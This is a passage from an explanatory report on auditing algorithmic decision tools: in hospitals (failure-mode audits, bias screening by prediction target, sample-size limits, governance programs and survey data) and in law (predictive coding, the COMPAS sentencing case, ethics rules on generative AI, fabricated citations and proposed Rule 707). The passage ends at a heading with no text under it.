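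Local validation is quick because the hospital already knows what happened to its past patients. A silent trial is slower, but it tests the tool on live data, which can differ from archived data, as happened with Michigan's infection model. It also gives the hospital a baseline measured before staff can see the alerts. After launch, a nurse who acts on a correct alert may prevent the decline it predicted. The alert will then look like a false alarm in the records, so a useful tool can seem to get worse.

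*Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, recommends that approval records include the vendor, version, device, threshold, reference standard, expected number of referrals and plan for checking subgroups. Without the version number, a hospital that sees a sudden drop in accuracy can't tell whether its patients changed or the vendor changed the software. When an update arrives, the hospital should ideally run it silently alongside the old version and keep a way to switch back.

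Programs with little money can run simpler audits. They might log which version of the tool is in use, track the number of referrals, agree in advance on what will trigger a review, and periodically check the tool's results in a random sample of patients. The sample should include patients the tool didn't flag, because a hospital that checks only flagged patients will find false alarms but not most of the cases the tool missed.

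### Listing the ways a tool can fail

A validation report gives average accuracy, which can hide a serious fault. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) propose a method for finding such faults, adapted from a general framework for auditing AI. They define a failure mode as a tendency to go wrong under particular conditions, rather than a single error. They also count a correct answer reached for a bad reason as an error, because the same reasoning is likely to lead to wrong answers later.

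Their main example is a tool that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The audit has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the tool is for and what it should achieve. Here, a detected fracture should lead to admission under the orthopedic team, with less delay before surgery.
2. **Mapping.** They trace the path from taking the X-ray to treating the patient and list what could go wrong along the way.
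3. **Collecting documents.** They gather descriptions of the data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model itself.
4. **Testing.** They look for the failures they listed and for ones they didn't expect.
5. **Reflection.** They decide whether to keep, change, restrict or withdraw the tool, and when to audit it again.

Mapping uses failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. Auditors score each possible failure for severity, likely frequency and how easily staff would detect it before it did harm. They combine the scores into a "risk priority number". The hip fracture audit scored only severity and frequency, each from 1 to 4, because staff would have had trouble detecting most of the failures.

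Engineers usually multiply the scores, which can give very different failures the same result. A failure that could kill a patient but happens at most once in six months would get 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a harmless one that happens several times a day (1 × 4 = 4). Liu and colleagues therefore say that auditors should use the number only to decide what to examine first, and shouldn't use a cutoff to declare a tool safe. They also want auditors to name separately any outcome so bad that it should never happen.

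Auditors begin testing a tool by reviewing its errors. In the hip fracture audit, these errors included an unusually high number of patients with abnormal bones or joints, such as those with Paget's disease. The auditors then labeled every abnormal hip in the data and found that the tool misread 50 percent of them, compared with 2.5 percent of all cases. If one hip in 100 is abnormal, a 50 percent error rate in that group adds only half a percentage point to the overall rate. The auditors also found that the tool had missed at least one extremely obvious fracture that a radiologist would be unlikely to miss.

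The next kind of test compares a tool's accuracy across subgroups that the auditors chose in advance. Some subgroups, such as age and sex, are already in the records, but others require clinical knowledge and extra labeling. One model for detecting a collapsed lung had an accuracy score of 0.87 overall, but it scored 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on those that didn't. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognize patients whose diagnosis was already known. It did worse on patients without a drain, who most needed the diagnosis. A developer who had never worked on a ward might not have thought to separate the two groups.

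Finally, auditors can change the inputs to see what causes the tool to make errors. Researchers who did this with a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays found that the position of the patient's shoulders and the markers showing left and right could both cause errors.

Hospitals can do most of an audit without the developer's code. Liu and colleagues argue that submitting new cases and seeing the tool's answers gives most of the benefit of full access. They give low priority to inspecting the training data, because a model can make almost no errors on the cases it learned from and still fail on new ones. That seems to weaken Pasquale's case for inspecting data. But Liu and colleagues still want developers to describe in detail how they collected and labeled the data, since the description can suggest which failures to look for.

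The response to an audit depends on who conducted it. A developer can retrain the model, while a hospital can add a human check, change how staff take the X-rays, or stop using the tool on patients it handles badly. Excluding abnormal hips would work only if staff could recognize them before the software ran. Excluding them could also leave those patients with slower care than everyone else, which Liu and colleagues warn could amount to a two-tier system.

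The method has limits, some of which its designers acknowledge. Two teams may list different failures for the same tool, and no list is complete. The method also requires clinical and computing skills that medical schools don't usually teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each imaging department appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit its tools regularly, but suitably trained clinicians are rare.

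### Checking that the tool predicts the right thing

An auditor who only checked for prediction errors would probably have missed the bias in the care-management score, because the score predicted spending accurately for Black and White patients alike. Two of the researchers who uncovered the bias helped write the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which starts instead with the label, the outcome a tool is trained to predict. Its four steps are to list the tools, screen them for bias, retrain or suspend the biased ones, and set up a permanent team to prevent new problems.

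Screening begins with a short table that lists each tool's ideal target, meaning what it should predict, next to its actual target, meaning what it does predict. Someone then estimates how likely the difference is to cause bias. For a tool that predicts missed appointments, the ideal target might be patients who choose not to come, while the actual target is everybody who didn't come, including people who had no transport. If a clinic double-booked the patients without transport, it would be penalizing them for being poor.

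No automatic check can determine what a tool should ideally predict. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest asking staff what decision the tool helps them make. In their example, the head of a population health team first says that the tool predicts "risk". Only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts next year's costs.

The data scientist then draws a chart with the tool's score on the horizontal axis and the ideal target on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each group. If the tool is fair by the playbook's definition, people with the same score have the same needs and the lines coincide. For the care-management score, the lines for Black and White patients nearly coincided when the vertical axis showed cost but separated when it showed chronic illness. Any single measure of need may be biased, so the playbook recommends repeating the chart with several, such as blood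 pressure and laboratory results.

Clinicians contributed more in an audit of the Emergency Severity Index, which nurses use to decide who should be seen first in an emergency department. The index depends partly on how many tests and treatments a patient is likely to use, which varies with race and insurance. At a large academic medical center, emergency doctors and nurses listed the serious conditions they would not want to miss. Other doctors and data scientists translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes they could find in the records. They cared most about missed cases because little is lost if a quick first assessment turns out to be unnecessary. They found that the index was much better at catching these conditions in White patients than in Black patients, though the playbook gives no figures.

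Another of the playbook's partners wanted to find people with uncontrolled diabetes. Its records showed blood sugar only for people a doctor had tested, and treating everyone else as healthy would have missed those with poor access to care. So it trained a tool on tested patients, applied it to untested ones and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest predicted risk. Such kits are one practical way to get the outside evidence needed when a label is faulty.

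The playbook puts less weight on whether a tool uses race as an input than on whether it predicts the right target. Using race can make a tool with the right target more accurate, and removing race does little to fix a tool with the wrong one. A hospital that already lists its tools' inputs for the federal nondiscrimination rule could add the two-column comparison of targets with little extra work.

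Obermeyer and colleagues say that a wrong target was by far the most common cause of bias they found while working with dozens of organizations. Those organizations may not be typical, and researchers known for finding one kind of fault may be especially good at spotting it. A hospital also needs the other method, because the playbook's chart would have shown the problem with abnormal hips only if somebody had already thought of them as a group.

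### How many cases does a subgroup audit need?

Either method can run out of patients. Suppose a group includes 40 patients who really need a home visit, and the tool flags 30 of them, for a sensitivity of 75 percent. The usual formula for the 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of true cases]

This gives 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 40) = 0.134, or about 13 percentage points either way. The true sensitivity could plausibly be between 62 and 88 percent. The hospital needs four times as many cases to halve the margin, because the number of cases is under a square root.

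The last column of the table assumes that 5 percent of patients are true cases and that the group makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients.

| True cases in the group | Margin of error | Patients of all groups the hospital must include |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±13.4 points | 8,000 |
| 160 | ±6.7 points | 32,000 |
| 640 | ±3.4 points | 128,000 |

A hospital with 16,000 suitable patients a year would need two years to collect 160 cases, and the vendor might well have updated the tool by then. Collecting as many cases from a smaller group, such as older women from one ethnic minority, would take much longer.

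The hospital must also decide what the audit has to prove. If it requires strong evidence that sensitivity is at least 75 percent, a tool tested on 40 true cases would have to find about 36 of them, or 90 percent. If it rejects a tool only on strong evidence that sensitivity is below 75 percent, a tool with a true sensitivity of 65 percent would usually pass. Comparing sensitivity between two groups is harder. With 40 true cases in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points, so a real gap of 15 points could easily be mistaken for chance.

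Testing many groups makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads to follow up in a larger sample.

The same uncertainty affects rules for switching a tool off. Liu and colleagues describe "hard stops", minimum levels of performance that a hospital sets in advance. If the tool falls below one, staff stop using it immediately. This avoids a long argument while patients are at risk. But if the minimum sensitivity is 75 percent and the hospital sees 40 true cases a month, a tool with a true sensitivity of 80 percent would fall below the minimum about one month in six by chance. A hospital could base the hard stop on several months of results and have clinicians review any bad month immediately. If a failure could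 kill someone, one confirmed case may be reason enough to stop using the tool.

### Duke's checkpoints

Duke Health in North Carolina has turned these steps into a standing program called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. The program divides a tool's life into four phases, with checkpoints along the way, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*.

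In the first phase, model development, the team tests the tool on past patients and must report clinically relevant measures as well as the usual statistical validation. The second phase is a silent evaluation on live patients. In the third, effectiveness evaluation, a limited group of staff use the tool while the team measures whether it helps. The last phase is general deployment with continued monitoring.

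A hospital in a hurry would be most tempted to skip the third phase. A silent trial can show that a tool identifies the right patients, but not that anyone will help them. At Stanford, the apparent benefit of the deterioration index came from the score, the alert and the joint meeting together, and a silent trial would have tested only the score.

*AEGIS*, a paper that presents an automated alternative to Duke's program, classifies Duke's monitoring as periodic human review. It notes that Duke's framework doesn't specify how to detect drift, a gradual change in the data or the tool's performance. The AEGIS software continuously runs a statistical test for changes in the data. It then sorts each new version of a tool into one of four categories: approve, approve with conditions, send for clinical review, or reject.

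The paper compares Duke's program with its authors' own product, so its table favors automation. Its point about speed is fair, because a committee that meets every few months could miss a fault for weeks. But a statistical test can't show whether a change matters. A new laboratory machine may shift every result slightly without harming anyone, and a change in who gets tested might be dangerous even if it looks minor. It therefore seems better for software to flag changes and for clinicians to decide what they mean.

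Few hospitals have Duke's staff. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* proposes five levels of oversight, from small practices just starting to use AI to leading academic centers, so that a small hospital has a realistic next step. Hospitals can also do some monitoring with existing resources. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a specialist hospital that checked its most common pop-up alerts within a few months, using its existing committee and the free analysis tools in its record software. The hospital picked out an alert about mismatches between patients' infections and their isolation orders because its performance had changed. Staff traced the change to institutional, design and cultural causes, then fixed the alert.

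### The Joint Commission's guidance and certificate

The Joint Commission is a nonprofit that accredits American hospitals, so hospitals have reason to take its guidance seriously. On September 17, 2025, it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the industry and hospital group behind the model card (CHAI, 2025). *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers clinical, administrative and operational tools and has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

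Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested it and checked it for bias, and whether the vendor will validate or adjust it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. After buying tools, the hospital should check them more often the closer they are to decisions about care. A sepsis alert would need frequent checks, while occasional checks could be enough for a scheduling tool. The guidance recommends using existing quality and safety committees where possible and keeping the hospital's board informed.

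It also recommends that hospitals report AI-related harm and near misses confidentially to an independent organization. This could help with the shortage of cases. A hospital may dismiss a strange error it sees once, but an organization that receives reports of the same error from 20 hospitals can recognize a failure mode. However, reporting is voluntary, and busy staff may not realize that a tool contributed to a mistake.

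The guidance tells hospitals to validate their tools regularly but sets no minimum number of cases and no standard of accuracy. In June 2026, CHAI released more detailed governance playbooks, developed with more than 100 health care organizations. The following week, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for organizations, not individual tools. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the certificate covers governance, data management, bias reduction, monitoring and training.

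In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced that it was the first to earn the certificate. The announcement describes safeguards and monitoring processes but gives no results for any tool. Such a certificate is evidence that a hospital has people and procedures for finding faults, but a patient or doctor would still need to see the audit to know whether a particular score works.

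### How many hospitals check their tools?

The best national figures come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association, partly funded by the federal health technology office. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems in 2024. The association asked those hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on local data.

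| Type of check | Checked at least a few models, 2024 | Checked all or most models, 2023 | Checked all or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

Many articles instead quote 44 percent for bias, from a 2025 study by Paige Nong and colleagues. Both figures come from the same survey. According to University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, Nong's team used answers from 2023, when 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. Those numbers closely match the 2023 column above, so the team probably counted only hospitals that had checked all or most of their models. In the same year, 73 percent had checked at least a few for bias. The 44 percent is therefore not current, and it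 does not mean that most hospitals never looked for bias.

Few hospitals reported doing no checks. For bias, about 5 percent did in 2024, and another 21 percent answered "don't know." But the person answering was usually the chief information officer, and a hospital that didn't know whether anyone had tested its tools for bias probably wasn't acting on the results.

The figures may also overstate how well hospitals check their tools. Hospitals reported on their own work, only 51 percent responded, and the survey didn't ask how thorough the checks were. A hospital could report an evaluation for bias after comparing two groups once, with a dozen true cases in each.

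In 2024, three quarters of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive models. Sixty-six percent named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60 percent department leaders, 56 percent a committee for clinical decision support in general, 55 percent a senior executive and 41 percent IT staff. Sharing the work makes sense because no one group has all the knowledge, but each group may assume that another has done the check. The playbook's single steward is meant to prevent that.

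The hospitals that lag tend to be small, rural or independent. These figures cover only hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Hospitals in 2024 | Checked all or most models for accuracy | Checked all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% |
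| Using the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Using another vendor | 52% | 45% |

The largest gap is between independent hospitals and those in a system. A system can test a tool once and share the results, which is efficient but may hide differences between its hospitals. Independent hospitals must test tools themselves, and 44 percent of them tested for accuracy in 2023, with a slightly lower share in 2024. Testing for bias also varied by ownership. It was done by 43 percent of government hospitals, 55 percent of nonprofits and 83 percent of for-profit hospitals, perhaps because a few large chains respond on behalf of many for-profit hospitals.

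Newer results show how many hospitals use AI, but not whether they check it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzes the 2025 survey and finds that 81 percent of hospitals used some kind of AI. Sixty-nine percent used predictive AI, and 77 percent used generative AI, which produces text. The most common use, at 73 percent, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. A year earlier, only 32 percent of hospitals had generative AI in their record systems.

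Most audit methods in use were designed for tools that produce scores. A note drafted by a generative tool has no threshold or single correct answer, so a hospital has to decide what counts as an error before it can count errors. The American Hospital Association (2026) has added questions to this year's survey about how many generative tools hospitals have evaluated for accuracy and bias. It also asks hospitals what share of their tools they have development and testing information for. The answers will be a useful baseline because the federal requirement to disclose that information ends on December 28.

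## How do lawyers and courts check the tools they use?

When a lawyer uses a decision tool, the opposing side has a reason to look for its mistakes, because exposing one can win a motion or force the lawyer's side to hand over a document. Few people outside a hospital have a reason to check its tools, so the hospital may never learn that one is making mistakes. How much the opposing side's scrutiny helps depends on what it can see.

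### Sorting documents with predictive coding

In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, a process called discovery. A large company may have millions of emails to search. Many firms use predictive coding, which *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (Remus and Levy, 2017) describes as machine learning that automates document classification in discovery.

Lawyers who know the case read a first batch of documents and mark each one relevant or irrelevant. The software learns from these labels and ranks the remaining documents. The lawyers then read more documents, correct the software's mistakes and retrain it. Some systems stop after a set number of rounds, while others keep sending the highest-ranked documents to reviewers until few relevant ones turn up. Lawyers usually read the documents the software selects before handing them over, partly to remove confidential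 legal advice.

In predictive coding, lawyers label documents themselves and a new model learns from those labels in each case, whereas a doctor using a readmission score rarely knows who assigned its labels. This makes the tool much easier for lawyers to inspect, but if a lawyer misunderstands a claim and labels the first batch of documents wrongly, the tool will repeat the error across the whole collection.

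Three decisions by Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, did much to settle the legal position of predictive coding. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case with about three million documents, was the first published American opinion to approve its use. The two sides had agreed to use it but disagreed about how. Under the protocol Peck accepted, the company would start with a random sample of 2,399 documents, train the software over seven rounds, and then check another 2,399 documents from those the software had rejected. The company would also show the plaintiffs its non-privileged training documents and how it had marked them. Peck refused to let the company decide in advance to stop at the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, because nobody knew how many relevant ones ranked lower.

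Keyword search, the alternative, was not very good either. In a 1985 test by David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers searched about 40,000 documents with keywords and believed they had found three quarters of the relevant ones, when they had found about a fifth.

In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck wrote that courts would now permit predictive coding whenever the side producing the documents wanted it. He left open whether that side must share the documents used to train the software, since the opponent could check the results in other ways. He also warned against holding the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human readers. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use predictive coding instead of keyword searches. Peck thought predictive coding was the better method but refused to order it, because the side that holds the documents is usually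 best placed to choose how to search them. An opponent therefore generally can't choose the tool, though it can challenge a poor result.

### Testing the rejected documents

The most useful check is to read a random sample of what the tool rejected. Suppose predictive coding yields 16,000 relevant documents and rejects 80,000. Lawyers read 1,500 of the rejects and find 30 relevant ones, or 2 percent. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the process found, is then:

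missed documents ≈ 80,000 × (30 ÷ 1,500) = 1,600

recall ≈ 16,000 ÷ (16,000 + 1,600) = 91%

The 2 percent figure comes from a sample, so it could be too high or too low by chance. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,500), or about 0.7 percentage points. The tool therefore probably missed between 1,030 and 2,170 documents, which puts recall between roughly 88 and 94 percent.

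An opponent should ask for recall, not just the share of rejects that were irrelevant. If the tool had found only 1,000 relevant documents and the sample had come out the same, the lawyers could still truthfully say that 98 percent of the rejects were irrelevant, but recall would be 1,000 ÷ 2,600, or 38 percent.

The margin of error accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for mistakes by the people reading it. If they overlooked another 15 relevant documents, the tool would have missed about 2,400 in total and recall would be 87 percent, just outside the range. Readers who know the tool rejected a document may be too ready to agree, so it helps to mix in documents the tool selected and hide which is which.

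Recall also gives every document equal weight. If the rejects include one email that proves the plaintiff's case, a sample of 1,500 has less than a 2 percent chance of containing it. Opponents use what they know about the dispute to look for such gaps. A plaintiff whose manager wrote to her every week can ask why the company produced nothing from the month she lost her job.

Opponents have difficulty checking the tool's work mainly because the other side holds the rejected documents. Lawyers often resist sharing these, or the irrelevant part of the training set, because discovery doesn't normally entitle an opponent to irrelevant documents and because how they marked the training documents may reveal their strategy. The two sides usually have to negotiate how much to disclose. Under federal rules, the lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies that it followed a reasonable inquiry, whichever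 tool the firm used.

### Who decides what is relevant?

In *The Uncertain Promise of Predictive Coding* (2014), Dana Remus argued that the legal profession had embraced the technology too quickly, on limited evidence of its benefits, and was giving up control of discovery to vendors and technical specialists. Deciding whether a document is relevant means interpreting a legal claim, which is part of what clients hire lawyers to do. The choice of software, training method and stopping point affects that decision, even when the choice looks technical.

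The later article by Remus and Levy complicates this criticism. By the 2008 financial crisis, firms had already passed much document review to temporary contract lawyers. In invoices from 2012 to early 2015, document review made up only 4.1 percent of the hours billed by firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. For many documents, then, the realistic alternative to software was a temporary reviewer, and a tool trained by the lawyer running the case might reflect that lawyer's judgment better than a temporary reviewer would. Remus and Levy still want professional rules to govern such tools, though they think some existing rules needlessly impede new technology.

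For *Automated Decision Support Technologies and the Legal Profession* (2019), Kluttz and Mulligan interviewed people who develop and sell predictive coding systems, and legal professionals who decide whether and how to use them. Lawyers reported relying on technical experts inside their firms and, increasingly, on the vendors' own experts. The interviews suggested that lawyers had a limited understanding of the tools, which could make them trust a tool too much or too little, and that there was confusion about who was responsible for the result. Kluttz and Mulligan concluded that it was unreasonable to rely only on lawyers, firms and judges to evaluate such tools, and recommended designing for contestability.

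Interviews can't show how often misplaced trust led a firm to withhold documents it should have produced. They might also lead a reader to overlook that the sampling test provides some protection, since a lawyer can read 1,500 rejected documents without understanding the algorithm that rejected them. But somebody has to decide whether 91 percent is enough for the case, and a vendor has an interest in saying that it is.

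### Risk scores at sentencing

A criminal defendant has an even stronger motive to find a tool's errors, but may lack the means to do so. Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offenses over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, the risk tool at the center of the dispute over unequal error rates. Loomis scored high risk on all three scales.

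The same report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. The judge imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Eric Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing violated due process. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and what conditions to impose. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently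 support the sentence.

These limits are hard to apply because diverting someone from prison is itself a decision about prison. A low score may help an offender, but a high score is not supposed to hurt one. A judge who refuses to divert someone because of a high score has arguably used the score in both a permitted and a prohibited way.

Northpointe treated the way COMPAS weighs its inputs as a trade secret, and neither Loomis nor the judge had seen it. The court thought Loomis had enough information to challenge his scores, because the report listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as the number of earlier arrests. He could correct any wrong answers and argue that other evidence contradicted the scores.

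That reasoning covers the input data but not the model, which might give arrests too much weight. Loomis's expert witness testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

At oral argument, the justices repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake and wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get." The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

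### Can a written warning work?

Instead of requiring disclosure, the Wisconsin court required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry the limits on its use and five warnings:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
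- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has finished validating it on people in Wisconsin.
- The developer designed it for corrections staff to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

An unsigned comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicts that these warnings will do little. They urge skepticism without indicating how strong the criticisms are, so judges can't tell how much to discount a score. Most judges also lack the knowledge to evaluate the tool, and its secret methods would prevent them from doing so even if they had it. Official endorsements encourage judges to trust the scores, and anchoring can pull a judge's own estimate toward a score without the judge noticing. The comment favors excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until more studies exist.

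Better wording could fix the first problem by stating how often the tool wrongly rates people in each group as high risk, based on local data, as a good label for a clinical tool would. The Wisconsin court said the warnings should change as research appeared, so its decision allows this revision.

Anchoring is harder to deal with, because people who have already seen a number can't reliably say what they would have decided without it. The sentencing judge in Loomis's case said afterward, perhaps correctly, that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" the scores but not "rely" on them, but an appeals court reading a transcript would struggle to tell which a judge had done.

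Some evidence suggests that Wisconsin judges don't simply follow the scores. In *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, a student thesis using state corrections data, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) found that risk levels may not correspond to sentence length. This would be consistent with judges heeding the warnings, but also with judges never having read them, since the seriousness of the crime largely determines a sentence. Experiments that give judges the same case with and without a score are a better test.

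### What lawyers must do with generative AI

Most lawyers are now more likely to encounter a chatbot than a risk score. In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. ABA opinions are advisory, but the state authorities that discipline lawyers often follow the model rules those opinions interpret.

| Duty | What the opinion expects of a lawyer who uses generative AI |
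|---|---|
| Competence | Reasonably understand what the tool can and can't do, and check its output |
| Confidentiality | Get the client's informed consent before giving client information to a tool that may learn from it |
| Communication | Tell clients who ask, and tell them unasked if the output will influence a significant decision |
| Candor | Make sure that filings contain no false statements or citations, and correct any that slip through |
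| Supervision | Set clear policies for the firm and train staff |
| Fees | Bill for the hours actually worked, not the hours the tool saved |

How much checking is enough "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task," according to a passage of the opinion quoted by Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. That is sensible, since a lawyer brainstorming questions for a witness runs less risk than one drafting a brief. For citations, at least, the check is simply to open each case and read it.

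### Invented citations

Many lawyers have not checked the tools they use. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first case to attract wide attention, a New York federal judge imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on material made up by AI, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged.

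The database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly number fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools for the decline and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

The decline is probably real but smaller than it looks. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, 944 of the cases were decided before 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 on December 29, 2025. More than 200 older decisions therefore seem to have entered the database later, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too. Courts also take time to rule, so this year's decisions partly reflect last year's filings.

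The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. An opponent can discover an invented case in seconds by searching for it, but somebody has to read a real case to catch a false quotation from it.

Vaquill counted 1,492 US cases in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction. Among entries that give a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204.

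Courts have tended to punish concealment more heavily than the original mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, complained that invented citations showed "no sign of abating." It fined the lawyer $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It too said an early admission and apology might have reduced the penalty.

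Some judges also make the offending lawyer pay whoever found the error. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Such awards give opposing lawyers more reason to check citations, and they cover work that a client might otherwise refuse to fund.

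Other countries have the same problem. A barrister's British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. The following month, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reported a ban over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes.

Lawyers who use specialist software still have a duty to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. The tools it tested are now old, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with errors by a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers.

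Lawyers who sign a filing in federal court already certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The Fifth Circuit considered adding a certificate about AI but decided against it. According to UNC Law Library, one southern state changed its court rules in 2026 to require that filings include a verification that their authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The state's approach seems better because it covers every false citation, including one copied from a colleague's old brief, though neither approach will stop a lawyer who signs without checking.

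Judges and arbitrators can make these mistakes too. In May 2026 Georgia's highest court vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin's database lists the case under both the prosecutor and the judge because of fabricated and misrepresented cases. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award for relying on authorities that did not exist. In 2025 California adopted a rule requiring any state court that allows its judges or staff to use generative AI to have a policy on it.

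### Proposed Rule 707

A false citation misstates the law, and a judge can check it by looking it up. AI can also produce evidence about the facts, such as a facial recognition match or an estimate of how similar two works of art are. When an expert witness uses such software, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side offering the testimony to show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, has a sufficient factual basis and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. If that side instead calls someone who only ran the software and knows nothing about how it works, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies, and the other side can't cross-examine the software itself.

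The version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 published for comment in August 2025 would extend Rule 702's standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. It would exempt basic scientific instruments. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces the text.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported mixed reactions to its draft rule. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system or whether unbiased validation tests could be enough.

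In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now, and redrafted it. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence". It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also requires reasonable notice, so that the opponent has a fair chance to respond. In June the supervising committee sent the proposal back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Lexvisio (2026) reported plans for a meeting with technical experts on October 15. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

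The new draft would give opponents much of what Loomis lacked, but it wouldn't have helped him, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing in Wisconsin or in federal courts. The Wisconsin court declined for that reason to consider his argument that COMPAS would fail the test for expert evidence. A developer might therefore have to explain a tool before a jury could hear its output, while a judge could use a secret score to help decide how a convicted person will be supervised.

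### When nobody objects

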